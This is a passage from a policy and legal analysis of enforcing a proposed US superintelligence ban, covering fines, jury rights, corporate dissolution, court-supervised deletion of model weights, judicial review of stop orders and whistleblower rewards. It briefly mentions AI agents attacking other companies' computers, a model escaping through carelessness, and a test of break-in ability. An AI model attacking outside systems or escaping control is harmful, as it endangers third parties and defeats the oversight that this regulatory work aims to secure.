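| Penalty at 7% of revenue | $3.5 billion | $1.4 million | Nothing |
| Penalty at ten times training cost | $1.4 billion | $140 million | $1.4 billion |

The daily fine would bankrupt the start-up but barely affect the large developer. A fine based on a share of revenue would be fairer between those two, but a laboratory that is trying to build a superintelligence before it sells anything would owe nothing. Companies could also put their training in a subsidiary with no customers, so the law should count the revenue of the whole corporate group. A fine based on training cost would reach the laboratory, and the agency can estimate that cost from cloud bills, but the penalty for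 reaching a given ability would shrink as training gets cheaper. Congress could set the maximum at whichever of the three figures is highest and let judges go lower for small companies.

The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take all of it for a reporting offence. A $3.5 billion penalty for filing a form late would be open to the same challenge, so the highest maximum should apply only to serious breaches such as unlicensed training.

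### When a company can demand a jury

An agency would like to impose penalties itself, because its own hearings are quicker than trials, but the Supreme Court restricted this in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had ordered the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court ruled six to three that they had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in the kinds of case that common-law courts traditionally heard. It did so mainly because the penalty was meant to punish, and also because the fraud charge closely resembled an old common-law claim.

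The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases without a jury, including a 1977 case about workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. An AI agency could argue that training without a licence is a similarly new offence. But lying to the agency resembles fraud and carelessly letting a model escape resembles negligence, both of which are common-law claims, so it would be unwise to base the whole penalty system on that argument.

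The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a safer method of imposing penalties. It had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, and on 4 June 2026 the Court upheld its procedure by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company that receives a penalty order can pay it and appeal, or refuse to pay. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury considers the case afresh without deferring to the FCC. The FCC can't collect anything until the government wins that trial, whereas the SEC could collect its penalties from people's wages.

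The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) stresses that the ruling depends entirely on how little effect these orders have. An AI statute that copied the procedure should therefore impose no interest or penalty for nonpayment before the trial. It should also bar the agency from using an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, though it could let officials consider the underlying logs and test results in licensing decisions. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with the majority about the jury but wanted to refund the carriers because the FCC's orders had led them to believe they had to pay. The AI agency's notices should therefore explain that a company need not pay before a jury trial.

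The main weakness is that the government might never bring the suit. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* describes a broadcaster who has run an unlicensed station since at least 2012, despite penalty orders dating to 2013. An AI developer could finish several models in that time. Congress should use the FCC's procedure but let the agency's own lawyers sue, an option the Congressional Research Service lists, and require them to do so within a few months. For the largest penalties, the agency could skip its own hearing and go straight to court. The Department of Energy already issues penalty orders for which it must prove its case again in court, so the same procedure would fit S. 2938 well.

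### The corporate death penalty

Even a very large fine can't enforce the ban on its own. If a company expected to earn $1 trillion from a superintelligence and put its chance of getting caught at one in four, the fine would have to exceed $4 trillion to deter it, which no company could pay. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead make companies "subject to the corporate death penalty", a phrase that Sanders and Casar use but don't explain in their summary. MeriTalk describes it as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Ganglani reports that a court would order it as the maximum penalty.

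"Charter" could mean either a federal charter to do AI work or a state corporate charter. Cancelling the federal charter, which the new department would issue, would end a company's AI work but leave the company in existence. A company's legal existence normally comes from a state, most often Delaware for large companies. State law generally lets the attorney general ask a court to dissolve a corporation that has abused its powers. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill, gives the theory behind this power by describing corporate privileges as "conditional grants of legal status made by the State".

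Wilkins (2026), in *If Corporations Are People, They Should Be Subject to the Death Penalty*, cites the case of the North River Sugar Refining Company, one of seventeen sugar refineries that combined in a trust in 1887. A New York court dissolved the company in 1889 for joining the trust. Wilkins sees the case as proof of what a single state can do, but the trust's owners reorganised as a New Jersey corporation in 1891 and continued to dominate the sugar business. A state that wanted to keep a rich AI company might also decline to dissolve it.

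A federal ban should therefore give federal courts the power to dissolve companies. Congress did this in the racketeering law of 1970, which lets a federal judge order the dissolution of an enterprise while protecting "the rights of innocent persons". The judge could appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company, to close the business and file the paperwork with the state.

Other precedents suggest that officials would rarely use the power against a large company. Since 1992, a national bank convicted of money laundering has had to face a hearing on whether to end its charter. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in all, but regulators capped the size of its American business and let it keep its charter. Section 8C1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines calls for a fine large enough to take all the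 net assets of an organisation that operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. That rule would fit a shell company created for a secret training run, but not a developer that earns most of its money from lawful products.

A court should wait for the appeals to finish before it dissolves an AI company, and a stop order can keep the dangerous project switched off until then. Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, lost its business before it won its appeal. A jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies that August, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were wrong.

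The sponsors' summary applies dissolution even to attempts to evade the pause, which is too broad. A court should dissolve a company only for knowingly building a prohibited system or defying a final order. It should be able to dissolve a single subsidiary, because otherwise a judge who wanted to close a large technology company's AI laboratory would also have to close its email and maps services.

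### Assets, staff and weights after dissolution

In an ordinary dissolution, a company pays its debts and gives whatever is left to its shareholders. If an AI company had $40 billion in assets and $10 billion in debts, its shareholders would collect $30 billion. If Congress wants investors to lose that money, the statute must also order forfeiture of the surplus. Creditors and unpaid staff should still be paid first, since few of them could have stopped the violation.

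The receiver could sell the chips and buildings to licensed companies. Lawful models that hospitals and banks depend on should also go to a licensed buyer, with enough time for customers to move. The statute should exclude the prohibited model's weights from the sale, because receivers normally have to get the best price for every asset, and the weights might be worth more than everything else combined.

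Researchers at a dissolved company would keep their knowledge and could start a new company together within weeks, much as the sugar trust's owners did. Congress could bar the responsible executives from running another AI developer, as courts already bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. Barring every engineer would punish many people who did nothing wrong.

### Orders to delete a model

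The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete AI models that they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and the pictures, and confirm this under penalty of perjury. A 2022 court order made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, pay $1.5 million and destroy models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete facial recognition data and algorithms and to tell outside firms to delete theirs.

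These companies settled, so the cases don't establish how a court would treat a developer that fought to keep a model worth billions. The FTC also acted because of where the data came from, while a ban on superintelligence would require destruction because of what the model can do, so the statute should expressly authorise destruction on that ground. The government probably wouldn't have to compensate the owner. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for their value. The argument for destruction without compensation is stronger for weights that can endanger the public.

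A leftover copy would also matter far more with a superintelligence. If Everalbum had missed a backup, some customers would have lost more privacy, but one surviving copy of a superintelligence could defeat the whole purpose of destroying the rest.

### Finding every copy

Sanders and Casar would have their new agency "supervise the destruction" of superintelligence, which suggests that the company would delete the model while officials watched. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a stockpile of nerve gas and count the empty shells. Deleting a model is harder to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a particular drive is blank but can't prove that no other drive holds a copy.

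A developer may have dozens of copies before it releases anything. If Larkspur saved the weights at each of ten pauses and kept four copies each time, it would have 40 files. Suppose its staff delete each file properly 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that they destroy all 40 is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

so at least one copy would survive about a third of the time. Raising the reliability to 99.9% would cut the risk to about 4%.

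A better method is to require that the weights leave the licensed machines only in encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted backup unreadable at once, including those that nobody remembers. The agency has to impose this requirement before training starts, because destroying the key does not affect unencrypted copies that someone has already made.

Inspectors can also find exact copies of the weights on a company's servers by searching for their hash, a short code calculated from a file, whose value changes if any part of the file changes. This search would miss a compressed copy or one with a single altered weight. It would also miss a smaller model distilled from the original, so the developer should have to list every model it trained on the prohibited model's output.

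The order should also cover every saved version of the model after the last one that examiners judge safe to keep. If a $139 million training run produced a prohibited model and Larkspur kept the weights from the ninth of ten stages, it could repeat the last stage for about $14 million. The order could also require Larkspur to surrender the training code and data, although its engineers would still remember much of the method.

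Reason reports that the ban bill also forbids possession, so an employee who found an old copy of a model on a drive would have a reason to keep quiet. The statute should give people a short period to hand over a newly discovered copy without punishment. Such a rule cannot recover weights that the developer has published.

### Keeping enough evidence for a trial

The weights are also the best evidence of whether the model was prohibited. If officials destroyed them in the first week, the company could dispute the test results, and nobody could check them. A company might even welcome the deletion because it would remove the evidence against it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve weights after an emergency order, so if Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide whether the duty to preserve or the duty to destroy comes first.

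Federal agents who seize a very large quantity of drugs can destroy most of it before trial and keep a sample for the court. This approach only partly works for a model. Examiners need nearly all of a model's weights to run it, so a sample would be useless, but they can keep the results of their tests instead.

The agency could seal one encrypted copy of the model, record its hash and destroy the other copies at once. Experts for both sides would then have perhaps 60 days to test the sealed copy on isolated machines, and a judge would settle disputes about the tests. The court would keep the test records, the training logs and the hash. After a hearing on whether the model was prohibited, the judge could order the destruction of the last copy without waiting for the criminal trial, which might be years away. The company should be able to ask a higher court to delay the destruction briefly,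 because no later ruling could restore the model.

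## Judicial review of licensing decisions and stop orders

A developer can ask a federal court to overturn the agency's decision to deny it a license or halt its work. Unless Congress writes special rules for these cases, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) determines who can sue, where, by when, and what the judge may consider.

### The default rules

The APA lets people sue if an agency's decision has harmed them and the statute arguably protects the interest they are defending. A developer that is denied a licence easily qualifies. A safety group that objected to someone else's licence would find it harder to qualify, because courts require a concrete injury to the group's members and may not count a small risk of catastrophe that everyone shares.

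A legal challenge normally starts in a federal district court, often the one nearest the company's headquarters, and the loser can appeal. Plaintiffs have six years to sue. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when a rule first injures the plaintiff, so a truck stop that opened in 2018 could challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI start-up founded in 2035 could likewise challenge a compute threshold set in 2028.

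Courts can review only an agency's final decisions. A refused licence would qualify, as would most stop orders, but a warning issued at a testing pause probably would not. Congress may want a company to appeal a stop order within the agency before suing. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), an agency can require this by rule only if it suspends its decision during the appeal, which would defeat the purpose of a stop order. Congress would therefore have to put the requirement in the statute.

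The judge normally considers only the evidence the agency had, and the reasons it gave, when it made its decision. The developer can't bring in a new expert to criticise the tests, and the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision with a reason they thought of later. This works well for a licence decision that follows months of testing. But the file behind a stop order issued in an emergency may contain only one alarm and a note of a telephone call, so the statute should let the agency add what it learns to the file before it extends the order.

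A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or that breaks the law or skips a required procedure. This standard is lenient on technical matters. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would not significantly harm the environment. It told lower courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This precedent would strongly support an AI agency's predictions about what a half-trained model will be able to do.

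However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to agencies about what a statute means. A court would therefore decide for itself whether "human cognitive performance" in the ban means that of a typical adult or the best specialist, but would mostly accept the agency's finding that a model passed 110 of 200 tests. If Congress doesn't specify the comparison group, the agency could spend years testing models against typical professionals before a court ruled that the statute meant a different group.

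### What the proposals provide

Roll Call's account of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describes plans, approvals and a new department, but mentions no procedure for challenging them in court. If the bill has none, the default rules for judicial review would apply, and companies could challenge the pause in district courts across the country. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, has no separate section on judicial review.

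Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that had asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order could seek court review within 60 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that ignored the order for 60 days while preparing its case could owe up to $1.2 billion, so most would obey before suing.

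The 2024 model act has the most unusual provisions. One clause, which Mowshowitz quotes, limits courts' power to overturn rules that make the act's AI definitions or scoring stricter. A court could not weaken or set aside such a rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the rule exceeded the administrator's authority. Suppose the agency lowered a threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^23 without the usual public comment period. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court would probably set aside the change. Under the model act, a company might have to prove that restoring the old threshold would pose no major security risks, which is nearly impossible because nobody fully understands the technology.

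Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at this clause, though he thought the two exceptions left reasonable room for review. The clause also treats questions of law as questions of fact. Evidence can show what a model does, but judges don't weigh evidence to decide whether Congress authorised a rule.

Another clause of the model act addresses the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. The clause declares that Congress intends to delegate such decisions and wants courts to interpret the act broadly. This general declaration would help, but a judge would be more convinced by a specific power to halt training runs above 10^25 operations.

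The act also tells courts to amend any part they find unconstitutional, rather than strike it out, so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Mowshowitz defended this as good law, although critics had mocked it. But federal courts generally refuse to write new statutory text, because that is Congress's job. Congress can instead write the fallback itself, as it did in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, whose fallback procedure took effect after the Supreme Court struck down the main one in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). An AI statute could similarly let a judge issue stop orders at the agency's request if a court ever held the agency's own orders invalid.

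Mowshowitz's better criticism concerns the number of appeals. A refused applicant can go to the appeal board, which can consider the matter afresh, and then to court. When a panel wrongly approves a dangerous model, the applicant has no reason to appeal. If the panel, the board and the court would each wrongly side with a dangerous application 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

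1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

The real increase would be smaller, because a court that finds a mistake usually sends the application back to the agency instead of granting the licence. Jules Robins, another reader of the act, liked that it gave a second official standing to challenge an agency head who wasn't cautious enough. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the president could probably fire that official for bringing a challenge.

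### Sending every case to one court

A channeling clause requires all challenges to be filed in a particular court, usually by a deadline. The Hobbs Act of 1950 does this for nuclear licenses. Challengers must go directly to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, which saves the year or more that a district court might take. They can file in either the D.C. Circuit, which is the federal appeals court in Washington, or the appeals court for their home region.

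In April 2024, Congress used a stricter clause in the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Under that clause, only the D.C. Circuit could hear challenges to the law or to decisions made under it.

| | APA default | Hobbs Act | TikTok law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First court | District court | Home court of appeals or D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
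| Time to sue | Six years from the injury | 60 days from the order | 165 days for the law itself, 90 days for a decision under it |
| Next court | Court of appeals | Supreme Court, if it takes the case | Supreme Court, if it takes the case |

The TikTok litigation is a good measure of how fast courts can move in an important case.

| Date | Event | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | President Biden signs the law | 0 |
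| 7 May 2024 | TikTok and ByteDance sue | 13 |
| 16 September 2024 | D.C. Circuit hears arguments | 145 |
| 6 December 2024 | D.C. Circuit upholds the law | 226 |
| 17 January 2025 | Supreme Court upholds it unanimously | 268 |
| 19 January 2025 | Ban takes effect | 270 |

The clause did not set a deadline for the judges. Both sides had asked the D.C. Circuit to rule by 6 December, and it ruled that day. The Supreme Court then took only six weeks. But the whole case lasted 255 days, long enough for 30,000 chips to complete more than two and a half training runs of 10^26 operations. A stop order that kept those chips idle throughout would have cost about $367 million at the rental price assumed earlier. A statute therefore needs a faster timetable for stop orders than for licences.

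The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok ban on 17 January 2025, but three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeatedly extended the delay until a deal for TikTok's American business closed a year later. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but Congress can overcome that presumption by giving officials a definite duty. If the licensing statute required a stop order whenever model weights left the licensed machines, a court could at least determine that officials had broken the law by not issuing one.

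If a single court heard every challenge, a bad ruling by one panel would apply to the whole industry, and no conflicting decisions from other regions would prompt the Supreme Court to step in. But for a superintelligence ban, the risk of rules varying by region seems worse, because developers could move their data centres to wherever a court had read the ban most narrowly.

### Who counts as a party

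The Hobbs Act lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge a nuclear licence. In September 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a local business, persuaded the regional court of appeals to cancel the licence. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. It held that only the applicant and anyone allowed to intervene in the commission's proceeding were parties. Texas had only submitted comments, and the commission had rejected Fasken's request to intervene.

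If an AI statute used the same wording, the agency could protect a carelessly granted licence from review by keeping objectors out of the proceeding. An objector could appeal its exclusion, as Fasken did without success, but that appeal wouldn't directly test whether the licence was safe.

Congress should therefore specify who can intervene. Reasonable candidates include the state where the data centre is located and a company whose computers the developer's earlier models have attacked. Each would still have to show an injury that a court recognises. Congress should not let every rival intervene, because a rival could use the proceeding to delay Larkspur or learn its methods.

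### Claims that escape the channel

Companies often try to avoid a channeling scheme by suing in district court before the agency has finished. In *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), a mining company did this to avoid recognising two union officials as its workers' safety representatives. The Supreme Court held that the company had to go through the mine safety commission first, because a court of appeals could fully review its claims later. The Court considered whether waiting would deny the company meaningful review, whether its claim was separate from the matters the special procedure covered, and whether the claim lay outside the agency's expertise.

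A challenge to the agency's own structure can pass that test. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sued in January 2020, arguing that the judges who heard Federal Trade Commission cases had unconstitutional protection from removal. Settling which court could hear the claim took more than three years. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a district court could hear it at once, because no later ruling could undo the harm of going through an unlawful proceeding.

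An AI developer could likewise sue in district court over how the agency appoints its licensing judges, but *Axon* leaves Congress room to prevent this. The laws in *Thunder Basin* and *Axon* did not expressly bar such claims from district court, so the Court had to infer what Congress intended. The TikTok law expressly sent the D.C. Circuit challenges to the law itself as well as to decisions made under it. An AI statute with similar wording could send structural claims there too, and the company would still get a prompt hearing in federal court.

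### Whether later courts must follow the agency

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that district courts in enforcement cases must interpret the law themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Before then, many judges thought that if nobody challenged an agency's order within the Hobbs Act's 60 days, other courts had to accept the agency's reading of the law. McLaughlin, a chiropractic clinic, had sued over unwanted advertising by fax. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law did not cover faxes received through online services, and the trial judge thought this decision was binding.

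For an AI agency, this could reopen questions that seemed settled. Suppose the agency decides that a training run's total includes the operations a model uses to produce its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and nobody challenges the decision in time. Two years later the government seeks a penalty from Larkspur, and a district judge decides that those operations don't count. Another judge might disagree, and developers would no longer know whether a run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations needed a licence.

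The Court noted that Congress can expressly forbid such challenges in enforcement cases, as it does in the Clean Air Act. The ban could do the same for published thresholds and testing methods, as long as companies founded after the agency adopted them could ask it for a new ruling and appeal the decision.

### Barring review altogether

Some supporters of a ban might want to bar judicial review of stop orders completely. The statute would need clear language to do that, because courts presume that Congress wants people to be able to challenge agency decisions, and they read unclear preclusion clauses narrowly.

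Courts are especially reluctant to give up review of constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee after he told it that he was gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss any employee when he considered it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the law gave them no standard to apply. But they could hear the employee's constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred them. The Court added that such a bar would itself raise serious constitutional doubts. A clause making the licensing agency's technical findings final might therefore survive, but a company could still argue in court that the agency had punished it for its political views.

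Developers would also raise free speech claims. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also conclude that limiting the release of open models, or access to models over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before someone speaks. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar objection to the whole 2024 model act.

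If courts treated publishing a model as speech, the agency might have to follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to act within a short fixed time, go to court itself and prove that the film was unprotected. That would rule out treating an unanswered application to publish a model as refused. A court might still allow this for applications to train a model, since a training run mainly uses computers and doesn't publish anything. The safest draft would have separate procedures for training and for publishing weights, and would require the agency to seek a court order quickly when it wanted to block publication.

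### Contesting an order at a criminal trial

A company officer charged with defying a stop order will want to argue that the order was wrong, but Congress can limit that argument. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Boston meat dealer who had sold beef above the wartime maximum price. He could not challenge the price rule at his trial because Congress had provided a separate procedure for doing so, which he had not used. It gave him 60 days to protest to the price administrator, followed by an appeal to a special court.

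In *Adamo Wrecking v. United States* (1978), the government charged a demolition company with breaking an asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act barred criminal defendants from contesting "emission standards", but the Court let the company argue that the rule wasn't an emission standard because it told workers how to demolish buildings. By the same reasoning, an AI executive could argue that a letter asking for more tests was not a stop order, even if the statute barred challenges to genuine stop orders.

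In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the government prosecuted two men for returning to the country after deportation. Their deportation hearing had been so unfair that they had lost any real chance to appeal. The Supreme Court held that they must be able to challenge the deportation order before it could be used to convict them. If an AI statute barred all review of stop orders, executives prosecuted for violating one might therefore be able to challenge it in their criminal trial. Giving companies a fast and fair appeal is the best way to keep that challenge out of the trial.

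*Yakus* is an old wartime case, and a modern court might not extend it far when the penalty is ten years in prison. The statute should require the order to describe the appeal procedure in plain language. It should also let employees dispute the order if they had no right to appeal on the company's behalf.

### Stays and who gains from delay

A stay suspends a decision while a court considers it. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges ask how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory can't repair, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies.

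Delay can hurt or help a developer, depending on what the agency decided. A developer that is refused a licence loses money while it waits, and a stay is little use to it because suspending a refusal doesn't create a licence. If the agency grants the licence and a state challenges it, the developer gains from delay because it can finish training before the court rules. A developer under a stop order has a strong reason to seek a stay, which would let it restart its machines immediately. This last case is the most dangerous for the ban because a court might allow a training run that it later finds unlawful.

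A rough calculation shows how a judge might weigh the risk. Let q be the chance that the halted run really is dangerous, H the damage it would then do, and C the cost of keeping a safe run idle. The halt is worth keeping if

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

For three weeks of idle time, C is about $30 million. If H is $1 billion, the property damage figure in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, the halt is worth keeping whenever q is above about 3%. If H is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.03%. A judge may reasonably distrust an agency that claims an enormous H, because a large enough figure would justify any order. The statute should therefore require the agency to present specific evidence of danger, but let the halt continue while the court examines that evidence.

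A 72-hour stop order will almost always expire before a court rules, and judges normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for short-lived disputes that the same company is likely to face again. Larkspur could use this exception if it planned more training runs under the same monitoring rules.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country when a narrower one would fully protect the plaintiffs. An injunction won by one developer would therefore not exempt the others from the ban. But even one developer could build a superintelligence, so this limit protects the ban less than it would protect a tax or benefit rule. The Court left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel an agency rule for everyone, and it did not forbid class actions.

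### Secret evidence

Stop orders may depend on evidence that the agency can't publish, such as an intelligence report or a test containing real weapons information, but the company will want to see it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified information.

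The government filed classified evidence in the TikTok case too, but both courts decided without relying on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, welcomed this because the government had kept the evidence from TikTok and its lawyers. The public record was enough to decide whether a Chinese company controlled an app, but it might not be enough to decide whether a particular model can design a pathogen.

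An AI statute could require an unclassified summary for the company and let a lawyer with a security clearance examine the full evidence. The lawyer would need a cleared technical expert to read the training logs and catch errors, such as the agency testing the wrong version of the model. Even then, the lawyer couldn't ask Larkspur's engineers about the classified evidence. Congress could reduce the unfairness by forbidding the agency to base an order lasting more than 30 days only on classified evidence. The company's own secrets also need protection, so the public court file should leave out the weights, code and details of training methods.

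### A model clause

A review clause could combine these rules as follows:

1. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges to this Act or to decisions under it, including constitutional claims. Applicants, companies bound by an order and admitted objectors may sue if the decision injures them.
2. They have 60 days to challenge a rule or licence decision and ten days to challenge a stop order. A halted company must first ask the agency's independent reviewers, who have five days to answer.
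3. The court should rule on a licence within 120 days and on a stop order within 14. It decides what the law means, and accepts technical findings that have substantial evidence behind them.
4. No one may start or resume training because a case is pending. The court may lift a stop order early only if the company will probably win and shows that resuming is unlikely to cause serious harm.
5. The company receives a summary of any secret evidence, and its cleared lawyer and expert see the rest.
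6. A defendant who had a fair chance to appeal may not dispute the technical basis of a stop order at a criminal trial.

Larkspur applies for a licence to train a small model on text written by a larger one. On 1 March the agency refuses, because it has included the compute used to train the larger model, which puts the total above Larkspur's approved limit. Larkspur sues on 20 March. In mid-July the court rules that the statute doesn't allow the agency to include that compute, and gives it 30 days to decide again. Larkspur has lost about five months, and the agency may still refuse if it finds a different danger. If the dispute had been over whether a test was reliable, the agency would probably have won, provided it had answered Larkspur's objections.

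In another case, the agency halts one of Larkspur's runs because a classified test suggests that the model can break into other computers. The reviewers uphold the order on day six, and Larkspur goes to court the next day. Its cleared expert discovers that the examiners mistakenly gave the model a password, which made the break-in look far harder than it was. The court lifts the order on day 21. The halt has cost Larkspur about $30 million, less than a tenth of what it would have cost at the speed of the TikTok case. The clause should delay the restart for 48 hours so that the government can ask the Supreme Court to intervene, because a later ruling may come too late if the judges are wrong about the model.

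## Whistleblower rewards and citizen suits

Neither the agency nor a court can stop a training run it doesn't know about. From outside, a prohibited run may look like a licensed one, because both use the same chips and draw similar amounts of power. An inspector can count the machines but can't see that a manager hid the model's failed test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, even OpenAI says it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it.

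An illegal run is harder to hide when more people know about it. If 200 people knew, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

With 20 people it would be 33%. If a law raised each person's chance to 5%, the figure for the smaller team would be 64%. Small teams may become more common if AI systems do more of the research. Colleagues also influence each other, so a loyal team could keep a secret longer than this calculation suggests.

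### Protection against retaliation

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were still legal.

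The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* responds to that complaint. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let someone steal a leading system
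- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a responsible manager, but the bill doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, blacklisting or harassing employees for making a report. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. For complaints to the department, the bill borrows its burdens of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee would have to show only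 that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The bill was still pending in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

A ban would make these protections more useful. An employee today may have to argue whether a danger is substantial and specific, but under a licensing statute an unlicensed run would violate federal law. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) says the bill can't reach its potential without AI laws whose violations employees could report. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* also proposes protecting people who report that a company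 broke its own safety rules. A licensing agency could achieve the same result by making those rules a condition of the license.

The bill offers no reward for reporting violations, which is a serious omission under a ban. If an engineer's report led a court to dissolve her employer, she would lose her job and her shares would be worthless. Protection against retaliation would not make up for these losses, because they would occur even if nobody retaliated against her.

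### How rewards work

The SEC, the financial markets regulator, has paid for tips since Congress created its programme in 2010. A claim goes through five steps:

1. A person voluntarily gives the SEC original information, before officials ask for it.
2. The SEC brings a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.
3. It posts a notice of the case, and the person has 90 days to apply for an award.
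4. SEC staff recommend whether to pay and how much, and the commission decides.
5. The person receives 10% to 30% of the money collected.

The percentage depends on how important the information was and how much the person helped. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was down from $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. A single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. In the next fiscal year, the SEC denied all 24 claims in the first quarter but had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people by August 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News.

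An employee deciding whether to risk a career will notice such swings. Congress limits the SEC's discretion by setting a minimum award of 10% and letting whistleblowers appeal a denial to a federal court. An AI statute should also set a minimum award and allow appeals.

The False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress passed after suppliers cheated the Union army, goes further and lets the whistleblower sue. This is a qui tam suit, and the whistleblower is called a relator. The relator files the complaint under seal and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. The relator usually gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. A company that cheated the government of $10 million owes three times that amount, plus penalties, so the relator would usually get at least $4.5 million.

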